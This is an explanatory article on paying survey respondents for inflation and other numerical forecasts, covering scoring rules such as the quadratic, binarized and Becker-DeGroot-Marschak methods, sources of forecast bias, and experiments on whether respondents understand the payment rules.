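# Paying online survey respondents for numerical forecasts: methods and known biases

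## What is measured when people are paid to forecast a number?

Economists and central banks often ask members of the public to predict a number, such as inflation over the next year, the price of an average house or the next value in a series shown on a screen. They ask because people's expectations affect how they save, borrow, shop and bargain over wages, and those choices help drive the economy. Much of this research takes place online, where a team can question a thousand people in a day. Some teams pay every respondent the same amount, while others pay more for more accurate forecasts. The forecasts often miss in a consistent direction, and the reason is harder to identify than it seems.

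A survey from September 2024 shows what such a task involves. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, questioned 1,000 US residents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer questionnaires for money. Respondents typed in the inflation rate they expected over the following twelve months. Some of them received $2 on finishing and the promise of a bonus a year later, when the government would have published the actual figure. An exact forecast would earn $10, and each percentage point of error would halve that:

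bonus in dollars = 10 × 2^(−|forecast − outcome|)

If inflation came to 3%, a person who had forecast 4% would receive a $5 bonus, one who had forecast 5% would receive $2.50, and one who had forecast 10% would receive about eight cents. This bonus is an accuracy incentive, a payment that depends on how close the forecast comes to the outcome or another stated benchmark. The formula used to calculate it is called a scoring rule. A comparison group received the same $2 and then a flat fee of $4 a year later, whatever they had forecast. The team chose the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same.

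### Points, probabilities and densities

A point forecast is a single number given as the prediction. Probability forecasts and density forecasts are also common, and the Survey of Consumer Expectations, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses all three. The New York Fed describes it as an internet survey of about 1,200 household heads who each stay for up to twelve months. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) gives the wording of the questions. For the point forecast, respondents say whether they expect inflation or deflation and then give their best guess of the rate. A probability forecast is the percent chance of a single event. Unemployed respondents, for example, state the chance that they will find an acceptable job within a year. For a density forecast, respondents spread 100 percentage points over several ranges of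 possible outcomes. The question about house prices has ten ranges, from a fall of 12% or more to a rise of 12% or more.

The density forecast includes information about uncertainty that the point forecast leaves out. Two people may both type 3%, although one is nearly certain of a figure between 2 and 4 and the other would not be surprised by 10. But density forecasts are harder to give. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, warn that a large part of the population finds probabilities hard to grasp. Armantier and colleagues are more optimistic. People in their trials were willing to give probabilities, and the answers mostly obeyed the simple laws of probability. Their survey also helps respondents by showing a running total and asking for a correction when the numbers do not add up to 100.

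### Who pays for accuracy

Experimental economists usually pay people for their forecasts. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace this practice to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 that the best way to measure how probable someone thinks an event is would be to offer them bets on it at different odds. Having money at stake gives respondents a reason to think and to be honest, while a bored respondent with nothing at stake can click through. Schlag and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which half the subjects said they would have reported different beliefs, often ones that were easier to report, if they had not been paid for them. These answers describe a hypothetical situation rather than observed behaviour, but they fit the concern that people put in less effort when they have nothing at stake.

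According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research-blog post on a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, standard practice in the field relies on complex incentive-compatible rules, under which respondents get the best expected result by reporting their true beliefs. The economist Paul J. Healy offers a simpler method in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, his public page of ready-made survey screens. For a guess about a number, he advises paying $10 if the guess is right or falls within a set distance of the right answer.

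Large household surveys, by contrast, do not reward accuracy. The New York Fed's survey pays $15 per monthly questionnaire, an amount its designers chose after randomly offering people $10, $15 or $20. In the first month, 61%, 66% and 56% responded, respectively, and 28%, 37% and 32% went on to complete all twelve surveys. The $20 group came from an older mailing list, which may explain why it did worse than the $15 group. Fifteen dollars was the most cost-effective amount for keeping people answering, but the test did not measure whether it made them answer well. Drobot and colleagues list the University of Michigan's consumer survey and those of the European Central Bank and the Bundesbank among the other surveys that do not reward accuracy.

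There are decent reasons not to pay household survey respondents for accuracy. Schlag and colleagues note that a household survey typically cannot verify an answer when it is given, so any bonus has to be paid later. Some answers can never be verified. The New York Fed asks employed people what they would earn a year from now if they were still in the same job, working the same hours, and that figure will never exist for anyone who changes jobs. A bonus also has to be explained, and it can itself distort answers, because a respondent who dislikes risk may change a forecast to avoid a very low payment.

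Researchers can pay respondents for accurate inflation forecasts, because one official figure settles everyone's bonus. Drobot and colleagues did this for an expected total of about $6 per respondent. Schlag and colleagues' description of such payments as "typically not possible" is therefore too strong for inflation. Whether accuracy incentives are worth the trouble depends on the subject. In the studies that Haaland and colleagues review, these incentives reduced partisan answers to political questions and had limited effects elsewhere.

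### Error, bias and noise

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign.) Forecast bias is a systematic gap between people's forecasts and a benchmark, while noise is scatter that averages out. Suppose that inflation comes to 3%, and that two groups of five people predicted it:

| | Forecasts (%) | Errors (points) | Average error | Average size of error |
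|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 | −2, −1, −1, +1, +3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Group B | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | +1, +1, +1, +2, +3 | +1.6 | 1.6 |

Nobody in group A guessed correctly, but their errors are pure noise and cancel out, so the group's average is the correct 3%. Everybody in group B guessed too high, and their average is 1.6 points too high. Surveying more people of the same kind would bring group A's average reliably close to the truth but would not correct group B's.

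The halving rule pays each of these two groups $18.75 in total, because each contains three people who missed by one point, one who missed by two and one who missed by three. An accuracy incentive rewards individuals for being close, whether their errors come from bias or noise. A payment scheme that makes people more careful may reduce the noise, the bias or both.

Forecasts in real surveys are very noisy. In Drobot and colleagues' survey, 500 people made a first forecast that had no effect on their pay. The standard deviation of those forecasts was 23.8 percentage points, even after the researchers replaced the most extreme answers with less extreme ones. The average of the 500 forecasts therefore has a standard error of about one point, which is half the size of a typical inflation target. A gap of about a point between such an average and a benchmark could be due to noise alone.

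### Judging a forecast

Researchers need a benchmark to call a forecast biased, and the obvious one is the realised outcome. When economists say that household inflation forecasts have an "upward bias", they mean that the forecasts have exceeded the inflation that followed in survey after survey.

This benchmark can mislead because one outcome can surprise everybody. If every sensible person expects 2% inflation, and a war then drives up the price of oil and inflation reaches 5%, all the forecasts are three points too low although nobody reasoned badly. Recruiting more respondents would not help, since the war would surprise them too. Researchers can separate bad luck from bad judgement only with forecasts from many years, with surprises in both directions. The outcome also arrives late. Drobot and colleagues still did not have it when they revised their paper in August 2025.

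Researchers can remove luck by making up the series themselves. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, showed participants 40 values of a computer-generated series and then had them forecast it for another 40 rounds. Each new value in such a series follows a simple recipe:

next value = average + ρ × (latest value − average) + random shock

Here ρ is the persistence of the series, the share of its current deviation from average that is expected to remain one step later. If a series has an average of 100, a ρ of 0.4 and a latest value of 110, the best forecast is 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 104. That was still the best forecast even if a shock then pushes the next value down to 95. If people say 107 on average, they are biased by three points whatever the next value turns out to be. The researchers also know what information the participants had and what they stood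 to gain, which nobody can be sure of in an ordinary survey. But participants have to infer the average and the persistence from the values they see, so even a very good statistician would miss the best forecast by a little.

The larger reservation is that a generated series is artificial, so respondents cannot draw on news, shopping bills or memories of its past. Schlag and colleagues add that such a series requires calculation, so payment may matter more in these tasks than it does for beliefs people already hold. A bias in these forecasts is good evidence of how people extend a row of numbers, but weaker evidence of how they think about inflation.

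Professional forecasts are a third benchmark, which Drobot and colleagues used in place of the missing outcome. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, 33 respondents expected inflation of 2.11% on average for roughly the same period, and their forecasts varied little. This benchmark is available immediately. It also reflects only what people could know at the time, so a later oil shock would surprise both the professionals and the public.

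Professionals also make systematic errors. Afrouzi and colleagues compared each forecaster's revisions with the errors that followed. If a forecaster uses news well, the revisions will show no pattern of going too far or not far enough. If outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after upward revisions, the forecaster has been overreacting. They found signs of overreaction in professional forecasts of economic series, stronger for the less persistent series, but in analysts' forecasts of company sales, most firms showed signs of underreaction. They caution that the test is imprecise when persistence is low. Even so, the results are enough to show that a gap between public and professional forecasts is a disagreement, which can be called a bias of the public only by assuming that the professionals are right.

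### Where a measured bias can come from

Suppose that respondents predict 5% inflation on average and that a trustworthy benchmark says 2%. The three-point gap has three possible sources.

The simplest answer is the belief itself. People may really expect 5% inflation, perhaps because food prices have climbed and they buy food every week. If so, the gap isn't only a product of the survey and may affect the economy, since people who expect 5% may ask for a larger raise or buy things sooner. But researchers can't observe beliefs directly and, as Schlag and colleagues stress, have only what people report.

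A respondent's forecast depends on the wording of the question and the method of payment, as well as on what the respondent believes. Armantier and colleagues ask about "inflation" because earlier work had shown that asking about "prices in general" leads some respondents to think of particular things they buy and so give more extreme answers. The same person can therefore give two different numbers without changing their view of the economy. Even a perfectly clear question can have more than one honest answer. If someone sees a 40% chance of 2% inflation, a 30% chance of 3% and a 30% chance of 8%, the most likely value is 2%, the median is 3% and the mean is 4.1%. A prize for an exact hit favours answering 2%, while other scoring rules favour 3% or 4.1%. Under a flat fee, respondents earn the most per minute by typing anything and moving on, so a strange answer may reflect inattention to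 the survey rather than ignorance of inflation.

The gap can also arise if the people who answered differ from the population the researcher wants to study. Much of the evidence on paid forecasts comes from opt-in panels such as Prolific, whose members signed up to answer surveys for pay. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), another opt-in panel, supplied respondents for a large share of the older studies before it closed permanently on 30 September 2026. A probability sample is instead drawn at random from a list that covers the population. The New York Fed's survey begins with a probability sample of home addresses from the US Postal Service's file.

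A sample drawn from a list loses people at each stage. Armantier and colleagues report that of 64,133 people who returned the initial postal questionnaire over two years, 50,089 had internet access and an email address, and 26,439 of those were willing to join a paid online survey. About half of the people the New York Fed then invited took part. Starting from a list lets researchers see these losses and partly correct for them by inviting more people from the groups that tend to drop out. An opt-in panel has no such list to start from. People aged 60 or over made up 30% of the New York Fed's respondents and 14% of Drobot and colleagues' Prolific sample; women made up 48% and 59%. Such differences may not matter much. If women's forecasts were two points higher than men's on average, the extra women would raise the overall average by only about 0.2 points. But comparing samples by age and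 sex doesn't show whether people who answer surveys for money think about inflation as other people do.

These sources can also cancel out, so an average that looks accurate is less reassuring than it seems. Schlag and colleagues give the example of overconfident people, whose probabilities are too extreme. A common scoring rule leads risk-averse people to report less extreme probabilities than they believe. If overconfident respondents are also risk-averse, their reports may end up close to the truth but further from what they believe.

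Random assignment can partly separate the sources. The inflation survey randomly assigned respondents to the accuracy incentive or the flat fee. Both groups came from the same panel and answered the same question, so any difference between their forecasts beyond chance must come from the payment. The comparison alone cannot show which group's answers are closer to its beliefs. The bonus may have led people to report a view they already held, or to form a better one on the spot.

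## Which payment rules reward an honest forecast?

An accuracy incentive can bring out what people believe only if its formula pays the most for an honest answer. A point forecast can honestly summarise a belief by its most likely value, its median or its mean, and different formulas reward different summaries. For example, a respondent might think that inflation over the next year will be 2% with probability 0.4, 4% with probability 0.3 or 10% with probability 0.3. The most likely value is then 2%, the median is 4% and the mean is 5%.

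Researchers often request "a forecast" without saying which summary of the forecaster's beliefs they want. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that scoring such forecasts is not meaningful, and proposes that researchers either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance or ask for a named summary, such as the median, and use a formula under which that summary scores best. Both remedies require the researcher to know which summary a formula favours.

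### Paying for a single number

Suppose that a researcher pays $10 minus 10 cents times the squared error. If the respondent reports a number r, the squared error they should expect is

average squared error = variance of the belief + (r − mean)²

The variance is 11.4 in the example, and the respondent's report does not affect it. The second term is zero when r equals the mean, so the best report is 5%, which earns $8.86 on average.

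Now suppose the researcher pays $10 minus $1 for each point of error. Raising the report slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, so this increases the expected payment as long as more than half of the probability lies above the report. The best report is therefore the median, 4%, which earns $7.40 on average.

The table shows the respondent's average bonus in dollars for four possible reports, under these two rules and two simpler ones.

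| Report | $10 − $0.10 × error² | $10 − $1 per point of error | $10, halved per point of error | $10 if within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.96 | 7.00 | **4.76** | 4.00 |
| 3% | 8.46 | 7.20 | 3.52 | **7.00** |
| 4% | 8.76 | **7.40** | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| 5% | **8.86** | 7.00 | 2.09 | 3.00 |

Drobot and colleagues used the halving rule for inflation forecasts. They write in a footnote that it elicits the median and is incentive-compatible for risk-neutral people. The example shows that this is not true in general, because reporting the median earns $4.05 on average, while reporting the most likely value earns $4.76. The first point of error costs $5 and the sixth costs only 16 cents, so the respondent does best to ignore the possibility of 10% inflation and forecast exactly 2%.

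The footnote is correct for beliefs that are symmetric and have a single peak, because their mean, median and most likely value coincide. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by the economist Clive Granger that covers this case. If a penalty depends only on the size of the error, the centre of such a belief is the best report. Under the halving rule, someone who expects about 3% inflation, and considers 2% and 4% equally likely, does best to report 3%.

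The exception matters for studying forecast bias because a respondent with the skewed belief could honestly answer 5% when paid a flat fee and 2% when offered the halving bonus. If many respondents did this, the bonus would lower the average forecast even if nobody had learned anything or thought harder. The size of this effect in practice depends on how many people both hold skewed beliefs and work out which answer the formula favours. Comparing average forecasts doesn't show how many people do either.

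With the prize for landing within one point, the best answer is 3%, even though the respondent is certain that inflation will not be 3%. That answer wins if inflation is 2% or 4%, so it has a 70% chance of success. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* explains that such a prize elicits the centre of the most probable interval of a given width. A narrower window would make the most likely value, 2%, the best answer again. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) point out a practical advantage of the prize. Because a respondent can only win or lose it, attitudes to risk do not affect the best answer.

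Percentage errors, which businesses often use to judge forecasts, favour low forecasts. A two-point miss counts as 100% if the outcome is 2 and as 20% if the outcome is 10. With the skewed belief, reporting 2% gives the smallest average percentage error.

A poorly matched formula can even make an expert look worse than someone who knows nothing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value and compared several forecasters, including an expert who knew exactly how the values were generated and always reported the correct mean, and a forecaster who said 0.05 every day. The expert had a lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). An expert who knew that absolute error counted would have reported the median and lowered that error to 0.86.

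### A linear score with a cut-off

Paying $10 minus $1 per point of error rewards respondents for reporting their median, as long as the error can't exceed ten points. Beyond that the bonus is zero, and researchers can't easily charge respondents for larger errors. Deducting 10 cents per point instead would cover errors of up to 100 points, but a good forecast would then earn only slightly more than a mediocre one. Many researchers accept a cut-off for this reason.

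Afrouzi and colleagues used one in their experiment with computer-generated series. Each forecast earned

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − |error| / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the random shocks, which they set at 20. Missing by 5 earned 75 points, and missing by 20 or more earned nothing. On MTurk, 600 points were worth a dollar.

They justify the score by observing that 1 − |error|/σ is highest on average when the forecast is the median, which in their series is also the mean. They don't account for the cut-off, which can change the best answer. If the score fell to zero at an error of three points, the respondent with the skewed belief would average 50 points by reporting 2%, 43 by reporting the median and 20 by reporting the mean. The respondent could ignore the possibility of a 10% outcome, because none of these reports would earn anything if it happened.

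Their conclusion still holds for symmetric, single-peaked beliefs. The truncated score has the same average payment as a lottery in which a computer secretly draws a distance between 0 and σ, with every distance equally likely, and awards 100 points if the error is smaller than that distance. The chance of winning is 1 − |error|/σ, or zero for errors beyond σ. For any distance drawn, the respondent's best forecast is the one whose surrounding window, extending that distance on each side, contains the most probability. When a belief is symmetric and has one peak, that forecast is the centre, whatever the width of the window. The centre is therefore also the best forecast under the truncated score. The same reasoning applies to the halving rule, with different probabilities for the distances.

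The condition applies to the participant's belief, but the researchers control only the series. Someone who sees a high value and thinks the next one will either stay high or return to average has a belief with two peaks. If the peaks are far enough apart, the forecast with the highest expected payment is near the more likely peak, even though the correct forecast given the series lies between them.

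The score also penalizes errors only lightly. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, a perfect one-step forecast earns 36.9 points on average, and a forecast that is always 10 too high earns 33.2. This bias is large, at half the standard deviation of the shocks, but it costs the participant only about six-tenths of a cent per forecast.

### Paying for a density

Drobot and colleagues also asked every respondent for a density forecast. They offered some respondents a bonus of $10 times the probability they put on the range containing the actual inflation rate. A respondent who put 20% on the range from 4% to 8% would receive $2 if inflation was 5%. The rule is easy to explain, but it rewards people for overstating their confidence.

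Suppose that a respondent considers three ranges and believes that their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Reporting these numbers earns

$10 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) = $3.80

on average. Putting all 100% on the first range earns $10 with probability 0.5, or $5 on average. Each percentage point moved from a less likely range to the likeliest one raises the expected bonus, so a respondent who cares only about the average should move them all. A person who is half sure then looks completely sure.

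Risk-averse respondents have the opposite incentive, because spreading out their answer guarantees them some payment. Someone who valued the bonus by its logarithm would report honestly, but researchers have no reason to expect respondents to value it that way. Drobot and colleagues concede that their payment rule is not incentive-compatible and say they preferred simplicity. A narrow density is therefore hard to interpret, because it could reflect either the respondent's confidence or the effect of the bonus.

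A scoring rule for probabilities is called proper if no other report earns more on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. Eyting and Schmidt give the usual strictly proper choice for ranges, the quadratic rule. Scaled to pay between $0 and $10, it is

bonus = $5 × (1 + 2 × probability on the correct range − sum of all the squared probabilities)

The last term discourages exaggeration. With beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares add up to 0.38, and an honest respondent receives $8.10, $6.10 or $5.10 depending on which range proves correct, for an average of $6.90. Reporting 100% for the first range averages only $5.

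The quadratic rule ignores how far apart the ranges are. Suppose inflation falls in the lowest of three ranges. One respondent put 50% on the lowest range and 50% on the middle one, while another put 50% on the lowest and 50% on the highest. Both get the same bonus, although the first forecast was closer. The ranked probability score corrects this by using cumulative probabilities, as *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) explains in a study of inflation forecasts. For each range, the researcher adds up the probability that the respondent put at or below its upper edge. The researcher then subtracts 1 if the outcome was at or below that edge, or 0 if it was above, and squares the difference. The penalty is the sum of these squares, which is 0.25 for the closer forecast and 0.5 for the other. This score is also strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast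 evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, gives a continuous version for forecasts that are not divided into ranges.

If people report their uncertainty only as a variance, no scoring rule can always make the honest answer the best one. Suppose one person is certain that inflation will be 2% and another is certain that it will be 10%. Both have a variance of zero, so the rule would have to make "zero" the best answer for each of them. But a third person, who gives 2% and 10% an equal chance, has an expected payment for any answer that is the average of the other two's. "Zero" would therefore be the best answer for the third person too, even though that person's variance is 16.

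Eyting and Schmidt propose measuring uncertainty by asking for several point forecasts, rather than ranges or probabilities, and penalising guesses that are too low and too high at different rates. If a guess costs *a* dollars for each point it is too low and *b* dollars for each point it is too high, the best report is the number that the outcome will fall below with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). When low guesses cost three times as much as high ones, this is the 75th percentile. The respondent with the skewed belief should then report 10%. They argue that the idea is familiar from everyday life, since people who would suffer more from finishing a project late than early quote a later date.

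### Paying for a probability

For a single event, the quadratic rule takes a simpler form. A respondent reports a probability q and receives $10 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the event happens and $10 × (1 − q²) if it does not. If the respondent's true belief is p, the expected payment as a share of $10 is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²)

Multiplying this out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q², which is the same as

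1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

The respondent can't influence p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the event is. The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so an honest forecast has the highest expected payment.

Under this rule, an honest forecast is the best choice only for people who care about nothing but the average payment. Someone who believes that an event is 80% likely and reports 80% will receive $9.60 if it happens and $3.60 if it doesn't. Reporting 50% guarantees $7.50. The honest report pays more on average, $8.40, but a cautious person may accept a lower average for a smaller gap between the two payments. If a respondent values money by its square root, so that $4 feels twice as good as $1, the best report is about 74%. A researcher who assumes that respondents are indifferent to risk would mistake this report for an overly moderate belief.

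*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced a method that replaces the varying payment with a varying chance of a fixed prize. A respondent who reports a probability of q has an error of 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. Once the outcome is known, the researcher squares this error and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The respondent wins if the squared error is smaller than that number, so the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happened and 1 − q² if it did not. Since the respondent gets either the prize or nothing, cautious and adventurous people should both want the highest chance of winning. Researchers can also use the method for point forecasts, with the squared error to elicit the mean or the absolute error to elicit the median, if they can put a limit on the possible errors.

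Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) illustrate this with an $8 prize in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The first three columns below come from their paper, and the last is the overall chance of winning for someone who believes the event is 80% likely.

| Report | Chance if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
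| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An honest report gives the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. Misreporting lowers that chance by (p − q)², so an answer that is 10 percentage points off lowers it by one percentage point. With an $8 prize, this reduces the expected payment by 8 cents. The expected loss is the same for someone who is 99% sure and reports 89%, but misreporting looks more tempting in this case because the chance of winning falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the event happens and rises from 2% to 21% if it doesn't.

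A different formula can't remove this weakness. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides (Healy, 2026), shows that because a chance of winning has to stay between 0 and 100%, there is a limit to how steeply a rule can penalize errors. If a proper rule penalizes small misreports more heavily than the quadratic rule does at some beliefs, it must penalize them less heavily at others. A larger prize does raise the cost in dollars. With an $80 prize, the same 10-point misreport would cost 80 cents.

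Under an incentive-compatible rule, the honest answer thus has the highest expected reward, but other answers may be almost as good. A respondent who rounds 77% to 80% lowers their chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and may reasonably decide that a more precise answer isn't worth the effort. Whether people follow the incentives at all is an empirical question. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experiments and conclude that the most popular rules discourage truthful answers in practice.

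### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method

Another way to elicit a probability is to find the lottery that the respondent considers just as good as a bet on the event. The economists Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the underlying method in 1964 as a way to measure how much something is worth to a person, and others later adapted it to beliefs. It is usually called BDM. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list of choices:

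1. The researcher describes 100 questions. Each offers a choice between $20 if the event happens and a lottery ticket for $20. The ticket has a 1% chance of winning in question 1, a 2% chance in question 2, and so on up to 100%.
2. The respondent names the question at which they would switch from the bet to the ticket. The researcher fills in all 100 answers accordingly.
3. A computer picks one question at random.
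4. The respondent receives whatever they chose in that question, either the bet on the event or the lottery ticket.

Suppose a respondent thinks the event is 60% likely but claims 75%. This makes no difference if the computer picks one of the first 60 questions or one of the last 25. If it picks one of the 15 in between, the respondent gets a bet they consider 60% likely to win instead of a ticket with a 61% to 75% chance. Claiming 45% can cause the opposite mistake, where the respondent gets a ticket with a chance of at most 60% instead of the bet. The stated number determines whether the respondent gets the bet or the ticket but doesn't change either one's chance of winning, so a lie can only lead to a worse choice.

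BDM makes an honest forecast the respondent's best choice under weaker assumptions than the binarized rule requires. Under the binarized rule, respondents have to combine their own uncertainty about the event with the two winning chances on offer, as in the last column of the table above. Under BDM, they only have to avoid options that are worse whichever question the computer picks. However, the financial incentive is even smaller. A 10-point exaggeration matters in only ten questions out of 100, where it lowers the chance of winning by five or six percentage points on average. Across all 100 questions, the average reduction is about half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule with the same prize.

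The same kind of list can elicit a median. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* offers respondents a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the unknown number is below some threshold, which rises from one question to the next. The person with the skewed inflation belief would prefer the 50% chance for every threshold up to 4%, since they put the chance of inflation below 4% at only 0.4. Just above 4%, that chance rises to 0.7, so they would switch to the bet on inflation. The switch reveals a median of 4%, whatever their attitude to risk and however high the highest possible outcome is. The *Toolbox* advises against eliciting the mean because it is a calculated quantity and eliciting it takes additional assumptions. But researchers who treat survey answers as averages of what people expect may need the mean, which is 5% in this example and can't be worked out from the median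 alone.

### Which forecasts to pay for, and when

Offering one large prize for the best forecast changes the task, because a respondent has to be closer than everyone else. Suppose that 99 other people are competing for $100, that 50 of them have said 2% and 49 have said 4%, and that winners split the prize equally. If the respondent with the skewed belief reports 2%, the expected prize is 78 cents. Reporting 4% is worth $1.20, because 4% would also be the closest forecast if inflation reached 10%. Reporting 10% is worth $30, since the respondent has a 30% chance of winning and would not have to share. Even someone who thought 10% inflation had only a one-in-twenty chance would expect $5 from reporting it, more than the $2 at most that a winner would get by reporting 2% or 4%.

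A contest like this can therefore lead many people with moderate beliefs to give extreme forecasts. The effect should be strongest when there are many competitors and they can guess what most of the others will say. Paying each person according to their own error solves the problem, because other people's answers then don't affect the payment. Announcing the scoring formula in advance, as Gneiting advises for competitions, doesn't solve it if the formula only determines who comes first.

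When a survey contains several forecasts, paying for all of them can encourage hedging. A respondent could give 2% as a point forecast but put most of a density on high inflation, to earn something either way. If the researcher pays for one randomly chosen question, the respondent can treat each question as if it were the only one. Drobot and colleagues did this in the group that had bonuses for both a point and a density forecast. Healy (2020) shows that paying one randomly chosen person is incentive-compatible on the same assumption, but warns that it dilutes the incentive. If one of ten questions counts, the 8-cent cost of a 10-point misreport falls to 0.8 cents. If only one respondent in ten is paid as well, it falls to 0.08 cents. Afrouzi and colleagues instead added up the scores from all the rounds. With about 80 forecasts per person, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so respondents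 have less reason to play safe.

Bonuses for forecasts of real events can't be paid until the outcome is known. Drobot and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that people value a dollar in a year's time at about 80 cents today, which made their $10 maximum bonus worth about $8 to respondents. They also held back $4 of the flat fee for a year, so that the two groups would differ in what they were paid for but not in when. A delay reduces the value of every possible bonus by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. It does weaken the reason to think carefully, especially for respondents who doubt that the money will arrive.

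The figure that determines the bonus may also never be published. The US has no consumer price index for October 2025 because government funding lapsed, as Dror Poleg notes on a public dashboard that compares consumers' forecasts with actual inflation. Forecasts made in October 2024 for the following twelve months therefore can't be scored against that index, and a researcher who had promised bonuses on them would have needed a substitute. Drobot and colleagues avoided the problem because they used a different price index and a date one month earlier. A careful researcher specifies in the payment promise which index, date and release will count, and what happens if the figure is missing.

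Researchers can avoid waiting for the outcome by paying people to match a number that already exists. Drobot and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that rewarded respondents for coming close to the average expert forecast. But this bonus elicits what respondents think experts forecast instead of what they expect themselves. A respondent who expects 6% inflation and knows that economists expect 2% should answer 2% to earn the bonus.

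Some questions have no observable outcome, such as what a person would have earned if they had not changed jobs. In a 2020 note, Healy reports no strictly incentive-compatible way to pay for beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify, and suspects that none exists. The closest substitute is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. Respondents earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents say yes and everyone had predicted 20%, a "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and a "no" scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

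The truth serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Prelec proved that, in a large enough group, honesty is then each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest too. Having to trust other respondents' honesty is a real limitation, which the quadratic rule and BDM avoid. Payment also doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a group that shares a mistake can earn as much as a group that is right.

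## Do ordinary respondents understand the payment rules?

Even when a payment rule is incentive-compatible in theory, respondents may misread or skip the instructions, or understand them and still prefer a different answer. Danz and colleagues therefore propose two modest tests of whether a rule also has what they call behavioral incentive compatibility. Telling people more about the payments should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the possible payoffs should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, failed both tests.

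### Reporting a known probability

Danz and colleagues tested whether people reported honestly by asking them for a number that was already on the screen. Undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned that the computer would select the red one with a chance of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in 10. They then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. If the stated chance was 3 in 10, answering 30% gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, so the researchers counted any other answer as a false report. Each student did this in ten rounds.

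Everybody read that an accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The versions of the experiment differed only in what else participants learned about the payments:

- One group saw the exact chance of winning with each urn, updated as they moved a slider, and saw the chance they had earned after each round.
- A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one overall figure.
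- A third group read a description without any of those figures. The computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, they would win if their answer was above the smaller number, and if it was blue, they would win if their answer was below the larger one.
- A fourth group knew only the prize and that honesty paid best.

About 60 people took part in each version. The table gives the percentage of reports that were false.

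| Information about payments | All rounds | Known chance of 50% | Other known chances | Other known chances, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Description only | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| Only that honesty pays best | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

When the known chance was not 50%, participants with the exact figures gave a false answer more than half the time. Few of these were misclicks, since the average false report was 17 percentage points from the known chance. Only 15% of this group reported the known chance in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that knew least.

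The last column shows the pull towards the centre. The researchers estimate that participants reported a known chance of 20% as about 29% on average. Economists had seen the same pattern under the older quadratic rule and blamed risk aversion, which the binarized rule is supposed to make irrelevant. In this experiment, participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

The calculator helped, so some participants evidently had trouble combining two chances of winning into one. Others may have answered 50% because it gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer selects. One participant wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money. Answering 50% was a mistake in most rounds, because an honest answer wins more often whenever the known chance isn't 50%. Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of the false reports on chances other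 than 50% to trouble combining the figures, 37% to other features of the payments and 38% to the task itself. These shares are rough, since they come from differences between small groups.

A further 60 participants started with the least information but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. This feedback made them less truthful, with false reports rising from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues treat this as more evidence of a bias towards the centre, but their breakdown doesn't fit that well. When the known chance was not 50%, false reports towards the nearer extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while those towards the centre rose from 3.1% to 8.7%.

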